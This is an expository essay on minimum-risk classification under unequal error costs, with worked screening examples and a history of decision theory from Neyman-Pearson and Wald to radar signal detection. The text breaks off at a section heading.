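# Minimum-risk classification when errors have unequal costs: theory and history in pattern recognition

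## Classes, evidence and costs: what a classification decision needs

Classification means assigning something to one of a fixed set of classes, using measurements as evidence. A laboratory sorts tissue samples into malignant and benign, a bank sorts card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, and a postal machine sorts scanned marks into digits. Pattern recognition is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do this. The evidence seldom determines the class with certainty, so every method makes errors, and some errors often do much more harm than others. Overlooking a cancer can lead to a patient's death, which is far worse than taking up a healthy person's afternoon with a needless second blood test.

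Minimum-risk classification accounts for the unequal harm of different errors. The user assigns a number to the harm of each kind of error, calculates the average harm expected from each possible decision given the evidence, and chooses the decision with the lowest average. Statisticians also call this the Bayes rule, after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, whose theorem supplies the probabilities. A simpler alternative, the maximum-likelihood rule, picks the class that best fits the evidence, regardless of the harm of errors or how common each class is. The two rules give the same answer when the evidence is very strong but can differ when it is weaker, as an invented medical example will show.

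### A screening test

Suppose a clinic screens people for a disease that one in ten of them has. The two classes are "ill" and "healthy". Each person takes a test that yields a single number, the score, which is the observation x. In real systems x is often a long list of numbers or an image, but the argument is the same. Healthy people's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ill people's scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but mean 2. The curves overlap, so about 16% of healthy people score above 1 and about 16% of ill people score below it.

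The prior is the probability of a class before anyone has seen the observation. Here it is 0.10 for "ill" and 0.90 for "healthy". In practice, a prior often comes from a count. In the lecture slides *Bayesian Decision Theory*, Christensen uses the example of guessing from a car's height whether it cost more than $50,000. Of the 1,209 cars in the sample, 221 did, so the prior for that class is 0.183.

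The likelihood is the probability of the observation if a given class is the true one. For a continuous score, it is a density, the height of that class's curve at x. At a score of 2, the density is 0.399 for the ill and 0.054 for the healthy, so such a score is about 7.4 times as probable in an ill person. This number, the density for the ill divided by the density for the healthy, is the likelihood ratio. At a score of 1, halfway between the two means, both densities are 0.242 and the ratio is exactly 1.

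Neither number is yet the probability that the person is ill. That is the posterior, the probability of a class after the observation is in, and Bayes' theorem computes it from the other two:

P(ill | x) = p(x | ill) P(ill) / [ p(x | ill) P(ill) + p(x | healthy) P(healthy) ]

At a score of 1 this gives 0.242 × 0.10 / (0.242 × 0.10 + 0.242 × 0.90), which is 0.10. A score that is equally likely in both classes leaves the prior unchanged. At a score of 2, the most typical for an ill person, the posterior probability of illness is still only 0.45, because the healthy outnumber the ill nine to one and some of them score that high too.

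Costs are the remaining ingredient. A cost matrix is a table that gives the cost of each decision under each true class:

| Decision | Person is ill | Person is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| "ill" | 0 | 1 |
| "healthy" | 20 | 0 |

C(decision, truth) denotes an entry, so C("healthy", ill) = 20. If "ill" is the positive class, this is the cost of a false negative, deciding "negative" when the truth is positive. The opposite error, a false positive, costs 1. Authors differ on the order of the two arguments, which often confuses readers who compare formulas.

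The expected cost of a decision, or its conditional risk, is the average of its row in the matrix with the posteriors as weights. For a person who scores 1:

- deciding "healthy" costs 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0 = 2.0 on average;
- deciding "ill" costs 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.9.

Of a hundred people who all score 1, ten are ill. If the clinic sends everybody home, it makes ten false negatives, at a total cost of 200. If it treats everybody as ill, it makes ninety false positives, at a total cost of 90.

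### Three rules for choosing

The maximum-likelihood rule picks the class under which the observation is most probable. The lecture notes *Maximum likelihood (ML) discriminant rule* describe this as allocating x to the population with the largest likelihood at x. At a score of 1 the likelihoods are equal, so the rule does not determine a class.

The most-probable-class rule picks the class with the highest posterior. Since 0.90 exceeds 0.10, it picks "healthy". This rule makes the fewest errors, ten among the hundred people above.

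The minimum-risk rule picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. Here it picks "ill", which is wrong in ninety of the hundred cases but has an expected cost of 0.9, compared with 2.0 for the alternative.

Other scores produce other patterns of agreement:

| Score | Posterior of illness | Expected cost of "healthy" | Expected cost of "ill" | Maximum likelihood | Most probable class | Minimum risk |
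|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.99 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | tie | healthy | ill |
| 2 | 0.45 | 9.0 | 0.55 | ill | healthy | ill |
| 3 | 0.86 | 17.2 | 0.14 | ill | ill | ill |

At a score of 2, the maximum-likelihood rule chooses the decision with the lower expected cost, although it does not use the costs. At a score of 0.8, however, it chooses "healthy", which has an expected cost of 1.4, compared with 0.9 for "ill".

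If all errors cost the same and correct decisions cost nothing, the decision with the lowest expected cost is the one least likely to be wrong, so the minimum-risk rule becomes the most-probable-class rule. If the classes are also equally common, the posteriors rank the classes in the same order as the likelihoods, and all three rules coincide. Statisticians worked out the general theory between the 1930s and the early 1950s. The average cost of the minimum-risk rule over everyone screened is the Bayes risk, and no other rule that uses the same scores can have a lower average cost.

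The first two rules can disagree even with ordinary numbers. In Christensen's example, a car height in a certain bin has a likelihood of 0.2081 if the car is expensive and 0.0597 if it is not. The evidence favours "expensive" by more than three to one, but the posterior probability of "expensive" is 0.438, so the car is more likely to be cheap. Under the third rule, acting on the less probable class can be right, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, regards as the essence of the subject. His example is a large card payment that a bank may rationally refuse even though it is most likely legitimate.

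The first two rules can only choose a class, while expected cost can rank any set of actions, provided that the cost matrix has a row for each. In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) gives the example of a doctor with a brain scan. The classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", but the decisions are to operate, to send the patient home or to do more tests. A rule based on the highest posterior can never select "more tests", because that option is not a class and has no posterior.

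### What counts as a cost

Elkan notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, as well as money. Medical examples often use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year only half enjoyable, for instance because of pain, as 0.5.

Gutmann (2025), in *Decision making under uncertainty*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, works through such a case. A man of 70 has a prior probability of 5/45 of mild cognitive impairment, and an online test raises it to 2/3. Gutmann assumes that a year of unmanaged impairment costs 0.038 quality-adjusted life years, or about fourteen poor days. The man can cut that harm by a quarter if he changes his habits and attends four months of cognitive training, but the effort costs him 0.002 whether or not he is impaired. Doing nothing has the lower expected cost before the test, about 0.004 against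 0.005, but taking action has the lower expected cost after it, 0.021 against 0.025.

In this matrix a correct decision can have a cost too. An impaired man who acts still loses 0.0305, the harm that training does not remove plus the effort. The choice therefore depends on the extra cost of an error over the correct decision in the same case, usually written c_FN for a false negative and c_FP for a false positive. Here c_FN is 0.038 − 0.0305 = 0.0075 and c_FP is 0.002, so a false negative is not quite four times as bad as a false positive, although its entry in the matrix is nineteen times as large. In the screening example correct decisions are free, so c_FN is 20 and c_FP is 1.

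The best action for Gutmann's patient changes because the evidence changes while the costs stay the same. The best action can also change when the costs differ and the evidence is the same. probml's *Bayesian decision theory*, a code notebook accompanying Kevin Murphy's machine-learning textbook, gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat COVID with a drug whose harm is equivalent to losing 8 quality-adjusted years. If infected and untreated, a young patient loses 60 such years and an old patient loses 10. These figures are illustrative and should not guide treatment. One patient in ten is infected, and a positive test raises the posterior to 0.80 for both young and old. For the young patient, the expected cost is then 47.73 without the drug and 8 with it, so the doctor should treat. For the old patient, it is 7.95 without the drug and 8 with it, so the doctor should not treat,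 even though the patient is very probably infected. This margin is tiny, and if the harm of the drug falls from 8 to 5, the best action is to treat everyone who tests positive.

Conclusions that depend on such figures are only as reliable as the figures. Elkan shows that multiplying every entry in a cost matrix by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to every entry, changes no decision. The clinic can therefore count in pounds or pence, as long as it measures all the entries from the same starting point. The ratio of the two extra costs does matter. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) takes a false negative in its medical screening task to be twice as costly as a false positive. If the clinic used that ratio instead of twenty, its person with a score of 1 would have expected costs of 0.2 for "healthy"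 and 0.9 for "ill", and the minimum-risk rule would classify them as healthy.

### The other maximum likelihood

In the screening example, the two bell curves were given. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, stress that outside simulations the true posterior is never available, and people have only models trained on data. A real clinic would have to collect scores from people whose condition it already knew and choose curves that fit those scores. The usual method for choosing them is also called maximum likelihood, and this second sense of the term is much more common than the first.

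Maximum-likelihood fitting starts from an assumed family of curves, such as all normal distributions, and selects the parameters that make the collected scores most probable. *Maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation*, a chapter of the pattern-recognition textbook by Richard Duda, Peter Hart and David Stork, derives the answer for the normal case. The method is to write the probability of the whole sample as the product of its members' densities, take the logarithm, and set the derivative to zero. The fitted mean is the sample average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from that mean. If the clinic's two hundred known patients have an average score of 2.0, their fitted curve is centred at 2.0.

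Fitting estimates a model's parameters from many people whose classes are known, while the maximum-likelihood rule assigns a class to one person whose class is unknown. A clinic can do either without the other. For example, it can fit both curves by maximum likelihood, take the proportion of ill people in a representative sample as its prior (also a maximum-likelihood estimate), and then decide by minimum risk. These steps are consistent, and the textbook chapter also uses fitted densities to compute posteriors for classification.

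The confusion is easiest to make with neural networks. Designers commonly train them to minimize cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. Gutmann shows that minimizing this average is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the data. For a classifier, what occurred is the class label given the input, so the network's outputs estimate posteriors. A program that reports the class with the largest output therefore follows the most-probable-class rule, even though the network was trained by maximum likelihood.

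### Rare classes and costly errors

One class may be much rarer than the other, and one error may be much worse than the other. People often treat these two difficulties as one. The screening example has both, but either can occur alone. If the disease is still rare but the two errors cost the same, the minimum-risk rule picks the more probable class. If half of those screened are ill and a false negative still costs 20, neither class is rare, but at a score of 1 the expected costs are 10 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "ill".

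The two facts also come from different sources. Counting patients can establish the prior, which varies from one clinic to the next. How bad it is to send an ill person home depends on what happens to them afterwards and on how much anyone minds, so no count can settle it. A new treatment for late-stage disease could change how bad the mistake is without changing the prior.

Ferrer shows that when there are two classes and correct decisions cost nothing, priors and costs affect the decision only through one ratio. Each term of the ratio is the cost of an error multiplied by the prior of the class in which it occurs. For the clinic, the terms are 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 for a false negative and 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 for a false positive, a ratio of about 2.2. A clinic where half the people are ill and a false negative costs about 2.2 times as much as a false positive would make the same decision at every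 score.

Rarity and severity can cancel. If a false negative cost 9 instead of 20, both products would be 0.9, and the minimum-risk rule would match the maximum-likelihood rule at every score. Using the maximum-likelihood rule therefore amounts to assuming that the cost of an error on a class is inversely proportional to that class's prior probability. This is sometimes a reasonable guess, since the things people screen for tend to be both rare and serious. In the original example, it produces too few positives, because a false negative costs more than the 9 that would offset the disease's rarity.

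*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) starts from the classical observation that the likelihood ratio depends only on the two curves, so it remains valid when priors or costs change. The clinic can give its curves to a hospital where half the patients are ill, and the hospital only needs to supply its own prior and costs. This works as long as ill people at the hospital score like ill people at the clinic. If the hospital's ill patients have more advanced disease and score 3 on average, the clinic's curve for the ill is wrong there, and changing the prior will not correct it.

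## Statisticians bring expected loss into classification, 1933–1951

The likelihood ratio does not depend on priors or costs, so a clinic can first measure how strongly a score indicates illness and then weigh the harm of errors. Statisticians developed the two parts of the theory in the same order. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the likelihood ratio is the best quantity for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. Others then worked out where to set the threshold for that ratio, and by 1951 they had a general method for classifying by the cost of errors.

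### Two kinds of error

In 1933, statisticians usually tested a hypothesis by calculating how probable the observations would be if it were true, and rejected it if that probability was very small. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that such a calculation could show whether any particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for a rule of behaviour that would seldom be wrong in the long run. Such a rule can err by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. If the hypothesis is "this person is healthy", the first error is a false positive and the second a false negative.

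Neyman and Pearson used an old problem of Laplace's, how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, to show that either error can be the worse one. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends, they wrote, on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on current ethical views. They left this balance to the investigator and put no costs into the mathematics. In a footnote to their companion paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), they did note that errors of judgment in the routine inspection of factory goods lead to financial loss.

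In Neyman and Pearson's method, the investigator first fixes the false-positive rate, for example at 5% of healthy people. Among all the sets of scores that healthy people produce 5% of the time, the investigator then finds the set that ill people produce most often, and classifies people with those scores as ill. Neyman and Pearson proved that this set consists of the scores whose likelihood ratio exceeds some constant.

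The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose a rule calls some scores "ill" but leaves out others with a higher likelihood ratio. Swapping a batch of the first for a batch of the second that healthy people produce equally often keeps the false-positive rate the same. But ill people produce the new batch more often, so the rule detects more of them. Such a swap is impossible only if the rule already calls the scores with the highest likelihood ratios "ill."

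One of Neyman and Pearson's examples illustrates how much the choice of test can matter. A statistician takes five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean and tests whether its standard deviation has a stated value, accepting a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting that value. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated value, the best test, which measures spread around the known mean, fails to detect the difference 42% of the time. A test that measures spread around the sample mean fails 49% of the time.

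They also remarked that when one set of scores is best against every alternative, even exact knowledge of the priors could not improve the test. This is true only because the investigator has already fixed the false-positive rate. Priors affect how many of the scores a clinic should act on, though not which scores are the strongest evidence of illness.

### Discriminants without costs

Classification had meanwhile developed separately, in anthropology and botany. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher used four measurements from each of fifty flowers per species of iris and looked for the weighted sum of the measurements that best separated two species. He chose the weights that made the difference between the species' average sums largest relative to the spread within a species. A new flower goes to the species whose average is nearer to the flower's own sum. Fisher (1938) showed that an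 ordinary regression gives the same weights when it predicts a number that codes for the species.

This method uses neither priors nor costs, and Fisher's criterion does not refer to errors. Bernard Welch connected the criterion to errors in a three-page note in 1939. He derived the rule with the fewest errors, which compares the likelihood ratio with a constant, and showed that for normal classes with the same spread it leads back to Fisher's weighted sum. Hoel and Peterson (1949), in *A Solution to the Problem of Optimum Classification*, proved which rule maximizes the probability of a correct classification for any number of classes. The rule requires the priors and the parameters of every class, and a second theorem gives the best way to estimate unknown parameters from large samples. Like Welch, they treated all errors as equally bad.

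### Wald makes loss the starting point

Abraham Wald, who had trained in Vienna as a geometer, lost his post at an Austrian economic institute after the Nazis took power there in 1938. He moved to the United States and soon joined Columbia University. In 1939 he published a paper that treated testing and estimation as two cases of one problem, choosing a decision. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, lists loss functions, risk functions and Bayes decision rules among the paper's definitions. According to Schneeweiss's *Abraham Wald* (2005), the paper contained all the main concepts of decision theory, though not always under their present names.

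Wald explained the idea more simply in four lectures at the University of Notre Dame in 1941. A manufacturer who must keep the quality of a product between two limits wants to know from a sample whether it is too low, acceptable or too high. In present terms, this is classification with three classes. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, pointed out that it is neither a test of one hypothesis nor an estimate of a number. Wald's general solution uses one function to assign a decision to every possible sample and another to give the loss from each decision under each true state. The expected loss is the risk. In industry the loss is often a sum of money, but Wald insisted that choosing the loss function is neither a mathematical nor a statistical question.

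A rule's risk depends on which state of affairs is true, so one rule may be better if the product is sound and another if it is faulty. Wald considered two ways to compare them. The first averages the risks, weighted by prior probabilities, and leads to the minimum-risk rule. The second chooses the rule whose largest risk is smallest, now called the minimax rule. Wald, who founded the theory, thought the first very reasonable when priors are available, but he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct them. He preferred the second, and so did not regard the minimum-risk rule as the theory's main result.

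Wald turned to classification in *On a statistical problem arising in the classification of an individual* (1944), which concerns assigning an individual to one of two groups. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), he used results about two-person games to prove that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions. That paper also covers the simple case in which the loss is 1 for every error and 0 for every correct decision. In 1957, C. K. Chow used Wald's work as the basis for a classifier he designed for character-reading machines.

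Statisticians combined known costs with known priors in a classification rule at the end of this period. Riffenburgh and Clunies-Ross, in *Linear Discriminant Analysis*, credit this to a 1950 article by George Brown in a clinical psychology journal. Anderson (1951), in *Classification by multivariate analysis*, then used misclassification costs as the basis for choosing a rule, derived the best procedures in general terms, and worked through a numerical example with three normal populations.

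### Deriving the minimum-risk rule

Suppose there are several classes j, with priors P(j) and likelihoods p(x | j). A rule d assigns a decision d(x) to every observation x. A member of class j turns up with probability P(j), produces the observation x with density p(x | j), and then costs C(d(x), j). The average cost of the rule is the sum over classes and the integral over observations:

R(d) = Σⱼ P(j) ∫ C(d(x), j) p(x | j) dx

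The order of summing and integrating makes no difference to the total, so the sum can go inside:

R(d) = ∫ [ Σⱼ C(d(x), j) P(j) p(x | j) ] dx

By Bayes' theorem, P(j) p(x | j) equals P(j | x) p(x), where p(x) is the overall density of the observation. Substituting this gives

R(d) = ∫ r(d(x) | x) p(x) dx, where r(a | x) = Σⱼ C(a, j) P(j | x)

The quantity r(a | x) is the conditional risk of decision a, the same average that the clinic calculated for a person who scored 1. A rule can choose its decision at each x separately, so it can take the decision with the lowest conditional risk at every x. This choice minimizes the integral, and therefore the average cost, because any other rule has a conditional risk at least as high at every x, and the density p(x) is never negative and does not depend on the rule.

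The argument holds only if each case can be decided separately. If a hospital has twenty beds, admitting one patient may exclude another, and minimizing each patient's expected cost separately could mean admitting forty. A limit on the false-positive rate also links the decisions.

With more than two classes, the rule can select a class that is neither the most probable nor the most dangerous to overlook. Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 0.5, mildly ill with probability 0.3 and severely ill with probability 0.2, and that the costs are as follows:

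| Decision | Healthy | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "healthy" | 0 | 4 | 20 | 5.2 |
| "mild" | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| "severe" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.1 |

The minimum-risk decision is "mild". Treating the patient as mildly ill does little harm if the patient is healthy and prevents most of the harm if the illness is severe. If all errors had equal losses, the decision would be "healthy", the most probable class, as in Hoel and Peterson's theorem.

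### Two thresholds for two classes

For two classes, write p for the posterior of the positive class. Deciding "positive" has the lower conditional risk when

C(+, +) p + C(+, −)(1 − p) < C(−, +) p + C(−, −)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives

(1 − p) [C(+, −) − C(−, −)] < p [C(−, +) − C(+, +)]

The first bracket is c_FP and the second is c_FN, the extra costs of the two errors. If both are greater than zero, the condition becomes

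p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This is the probability threshold. For the clinic it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the clinic should treat a person as ill if the probability of illness exceeds about 5%. When the two errors have equal costs, the threshold is one half.

The formula also accounts for the two earlier medical examples. Gutmann's extra costs give a threshold of 0.21, and the online test moved his patient's probability across it. In the COVID example, the threshold is 8/60, or 0.13, for the young patient and 8/10, or 0.80, for the old one. The old patient's threshold is just above the probability of 0.795 that a positive test gives.

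A second version of the rule uses the likelihood ratio L(x). Bayes' theorem implies that p/(1 − p) equals L(x) multiplied by the positive prior and divided by the negative prior. Substituting this into (1 − p) c_FP < p c_FN gives

L(x) > (c_FP × negative prior) / (c_FN × positive prior)

For the clinic, the right-hand side is (1 × 0.90)/(20 × 0.10), or 0.45, so the clinic should act even on a score somewhat more typical of healthy people than of ill people. The likelihood ratio for its two bell curves is e^(2x − 2), which reaches 0.45 at a score of 0.60.

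The two thresholds always lead to the same decision, but only the likelihood-ratio threshold depends on the prior. At a hospital where half the patients are ill, the probability threshold is still 0.048, while the posterior probability of illness is higher at every score. The likelihood ratio at every score is unchanged, but its threshold drops to 0.05. With either threshold, the hospital should classify everyone who scores above −0.50 as ill. A common mistake is to adjust for the new prior twice, once in the posterior and again in the threshold.

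According to lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, relative costs are often easier to specify than actual ones, and both formulas need only the ratio of the costs. A doctor who could not put a number on the harm of an overlooked illness may still be able to judge that it is about twenty times as bad as a needless treatment.

### Costs shift a boundary between normal classes

Most classifiers use several measurements, so that x is a point in a space and the rule divides the space into regions. Suppose each class follows a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve's counterpart in several dimensions. The positive class has mean μ₊, the negative class has mean μ₋, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The squared terms in x are then the same for both classes and cancel in the likelihood ratio,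 leaving

ln L(x) = wᵀx − ½ wᵀ(μ₊ + μ₋), where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here wᵀx is a weighted sum of the measurements, with the entries of w as weights. The minimum-risk rule decides "positive" when

wᵀx > ½ wᵀ(μ₊ + μ₋) + ln [ (c_FP × negative prior) / (c_FN × positive prior) ]

Costs and priors appear only in the last term, which is a constant. The weights w, which set the boundary's direction, depend only on the means and the covariance. Changing the costs therefore shifts the boundary without rotating it.

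Suppose the clinic adds a second measurement, independent of the first, that averages 0 in healthy people and 1 in ill people, with standard deviation 1 in both. The weights are 2 for the first measurement and 1 for the second. The maximum-likelihood rule classifies a person as ill when 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2.5. The clinic's costs and priors add ln 0.45, or −0.80, to this threshold, so the minimum-risk rule lowers it to 1.70. On a graph of the two measurements, the two rules' boundaries are parallel lines.

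Neyman and Pearson had already found this geometry in 1933. In their example, a test of the mean of a normal population, different values of the constant gave parallel boundaries in the space of samples. Wald's lectures contain a more general version of this result. When one family of regions is best against every alternative, the losses he introduced affect only the size of the region to use.

The vector w is also the set of weights Fisher found in 1936. Fisher's cutoff, halfway between the two averages, is the boundary of the maximum-likelihood rule. Riffenburgh and Clunies-Ross trace this cutoff to both Fisher and Mildred Barnard's 1935 study of Egyptian skulls, and they describe it as the one in use at the end of the 1950s. When the rarity of a class and the severity of misclassifying its members do not cancel out, a user need only change the cutoff, not Fisher's weights.

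The size of the change depends on how much the classes overlap. With one measurement, the cutoff moves by the logarithm of the threshold, multiplied by the variance and divided by the distance between the means. The clinic's cutoff moves from 1 to 0.60. If ill people scored 4 on average instead of 2, it would move only from 2 to 1.80, and few people would score between those two cutoffs.

These results fail if the covariances differ, because the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary becomes a curve. Riffenburgh and Clunies-Ross expected unequal covariances in the measurements of two Hawaiian tunas, one larger than the other. For a single measurement, suppose the clinic's ill people still average 2 but have a standard deviation of 2. The minimum-risk rule then calls "ill" everyone who scores above 0.56 or below −1.89, because very low scores are also more common among the ill. If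 a false negative cost more than about 35 times as much as a false positive, the rule would call everybody ill, whatever their score.

A designer may still want a straight boundary when the covariance matrices differ, because it is simple. In *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices*, Anderson and Bahadur (1962) identified the straight boundaries that no other straight boundary beats on both error rates. When the costs change, the best of these can change direction as well as position, so the designer has to reconsider the weights along with the cutoff.

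### When priors or costs are missing

The minimum-risk rule requires both priors and costs. Riffenburgh and Clunies-Ross distinguished four situations, in which the user has both, only the priors, only the costs, or neither. The Neyman-Pearson and minimax criteria are the main alternatives when priors or costs are missing, and for two classes each also leads to a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

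The exchange argument established this for the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The argument for the minimax criterion treats the clinic's expected cost among ill people and among healthy people separately. Lowering the cutoff reduces the cost among ill people and raises it among healthy people. The two are equal, at 0.49 per person, when the cutoff is a score of 0.03. The minimum-risk rule would choose the same cutoff if 26% of people were ill, so no rule has an average cost below 0.49 at that prior. Every other rule must therefore have an expected cost of at least 0.49 in one of the two classes, so none has a better worst case.

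Applied to the clinic's single test, the criteria give very different results:

| Rule | Likelihood-ratio threshold | Score cutoff | False positives among the healthy | False negatives among the ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.14 | 0.03 | 49% | 2% |
| Minimum risk | 0.45 | 0.60 | 27% | 8% |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 5% limit | 3.6 | 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
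| Most probable class | 9 | 2.10 | 2% | 54% |

The case for the minimum-risk rule is strong when the priors have a factual basis. Neyman's retrospective *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making* (1962) gives an example from genetics in which Mendel's laws supply both the prior and the likelihoods. A plant that shows a dominant trait and descends from a self-fertilized hybrid has a one-in-three chance of being purebred. If it is then self-fertilized and all ten of its offspring show the trait, the probability rises to about 90%.

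Neyman regarded such cases as rare. A buyer who inspects lots of shoes has no obvious reason to treat a lot from San Francisco and a lot from New York as draws from one distribution of quality. Neyman and Pearson (1928), in *On the use and interpretation of certain test criteria*, had already objected that the prior follows from the problem itself only in exceptional cases, and that assuming a definite form for it is arbitrary.

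The Neyman-Pearson criterion requires neither priors nor costs, which is its main attraction when people dispute them. For example, doctors and insurers who disagree about how harmful it is to miss an illness may still agree that a clinic should falsely alarm no more than 5% of healthy people. Designers of radar receivers later used the criterion for similar reasons.

A limit of this kind still implies a cost ratio. At a prior of 10%, the clinic's 5% limit is the best policy only if a false negative is about 2.5 times as bad as a false positive. At the hospital where half the patients are ill, the same limit implies that a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a false negative. People who agree on the limit may not have intended either judgment.

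A fixed limit can also waste good evidence. If a better test gave ill people an average score of 6, a cutoff of 3 would misclassify only 0.13% of each group. An investigator who kept the 5% limit would still alarm one healthy person in twenty, to detect very few additional ill people. The limit makes more sense as a cap that the investigator revises when the evidence improves than as a permanent target.

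The minimax criterion suits a user who knows the costs but not the priors, or who expects the priors to change. If 10% of people are ill, the clinic's minimum-risk cutoff has an average cost of 0.41 and the minimax cutoff 0.49. If the proportion rises to 40% and nobody adjusts the cutoffs, the average cost of the minimum-risk cutoff rises to 0.81, while that of the minimax cutoff stays at 0.49. This constant cost was one of the properties Wald valued most, because the user can know the risk without knowing the prior. But to achieve it, the clinic must treat almost half of all healthy people as ill, which is hard to justify if it could establish the prior by counting past patients.

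Fairness can also be a reason to use minimax. Riffenburgh and Clunies-Ross compare a company dividing goods between two of its own shops with an independent mediator who sets a quality standard for a buyer and a seller. The company bears both kinds of loss, so it should minimize the total. The mediator should make the two parties' risks equal, even if that raises the total.

Several early writers on classification favoured worst-case rules. Riffenburgh and Clunies-Ross credit Welch's 1939 note with introducing one, and in 1945 the mathematician Richard von Mises looked for the division into groups that maximizes the lowest success rate in any group. When both errors cost the same and the classes are normal with the same spread, this criterion gives Fisher's halfway cutoff. In that case the maximum-likelihood rule can be justified without assuming equal priors, because it limits the error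 rate to 16% in the clinic's example, however many people are ill.

An unknown prior can sometimes be estimated, though, when many similar cases are decided together. Neyman describes a method for this that Herbert Robbins published in 1950. Robbins took two normal classes with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, which is the clinic's problem with every score lowered by 1, and counted all errors equally. He used the average of all the observations to estimate roughly what proportion of cases belongs to each class, without knowing the class of any single case, and used this estimate in place of the prior. If one class makes up 10% of the cases, the expected error rate is about 7%, compared with 16% for the halfway cutoff, and about a hundred cases are enough to come close to that figure.

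Neyman admitted that some people might find the procedure revolting, because the verdict on one manufacturer's shoes would depend partly on defects in its competitors' shoes. He also noted its narrow scope. Robbins's method covered only problems with two fully specified alternatives, and a real lot of shoes can contain any number of defective pairs.

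## Signal detection and the gain over the maximum-likelihood rule, 1950–1973

A radar operator usually has only two possibilities to consider, that the voltage in the receiver comes from noise alone or that it comes from noise plus an echo. Physicists could calculate how often noise produces each voltage, so the problem met the conditions of Neyman and Pearson's theorem unusually well. Engineers used the theorem to design receivers that separate the evidence from the costs of acting on it. Psychologists then applied the same design to human perception, and by 1973 they had also worked out how much a wrong threshold matters.

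### A receiver in two parts

During the Second World War, researchers at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to know how faint an echo a radar operator could detect. They often assumed that an echo becomes detectable when it shifts the average deflection on the screen by about one standard deviation of the noise, but only experiments could supply the exact multiple. The physicist A. J. F. Siegert proposed the "ideal observer", a standard that needed no such constant. Lawson and Uhlenbeck (1950) set it out in detail in *Threshold Signals*.

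The ideal observer is an imaginary operator who answers correctly as often as the noise allows. Suppose an echo is present in half of a long series of trials, and the operator sees several sweeps of the screen in each trial. For each sweep, the ideal observer divides the probability of the deflection with an echo present by its probability under noise alone, and then multiplies the ratios. Lawson and Uhlenbeck show that answering "echo" whenever the product exceeds 1 gives the fewest errors. They also show that the power of the weakest detectable echo falls with the square root of the number of sweeps, so an operator needs about four times as many sweeps to detect an echo with half the power.

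A footnote in the book describes this theory as practically identical to Neyman and Pearson's. Neyman and Pearson let the investigator choose the threshold, while Siegert's observer always uses 1. That value is right because echoes are present half the time and both errors count equally. Under these conditions, the maximum-likelihood, most-probable-class and minimum-risk rules coincide. But when an operator watches a nearly empty sky for bombers, echoes are rare, which is a reason to raise the threshold, and missing one could be disastrous, which is a reason to lower it.

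Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, separated the threshold from the rest of the receiver. They found that the several definitions of the best receiver available to engineers, including Neyman and Pearson's and Siegert's, all lead to the same device, whose output is the likelihood ratio of the incoming voltage. The observer compares this output with an "operating level", and chooses the level according to the acceptable rate of false positives, the priors and the relative importance of the errors. An engineer can therefore build the device, which requires all the difficult mathematics, without knowing who will use it or for what. If the costs change, the user adjusts the operating level.

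In the same issue, Van Meter and Middleton (1954) reached this result from decision theory in *Modern statistical approaches to reception in communication theory*. They treated reception as a statistical decision with an associated risk and found that likelihood-ratio receivers are optimal as a class. Earlier definitions of the best receiver became special cases. They also calculated the Bayes risk and the minimax risk for detecting a radio pulse in noise.

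Peterson and colleagues used the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, to compare receivers without fixing a threshold. It plots the proportion of signals detected against the proportion of false positives, with one point for each threshold. On the curve for the clinic's screening test, a cutoff of 1.00 detects 84% of ill people with 16% false positives, and a cutoff of 0.60 detects 92% with 27% false positives.

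The shape of the ROC curve depends only on the evidence, while priors and costs determine which point on it to use. If the clinic lowers its cutoff slightly, it adds a few detections and a few false positives, in proportion to the heights of the two bell curves at that score. The slope at each point on the ROC curve is therefore the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cutoff, as Ashby and Wenger (2023) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory*. The maximum-likelihood rule uses the point where the slope is 1, and the minimum-risk rule uses the point where the slope equals its own threshold, 0.45 for the clinic.

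### Paying people to move their thresholds

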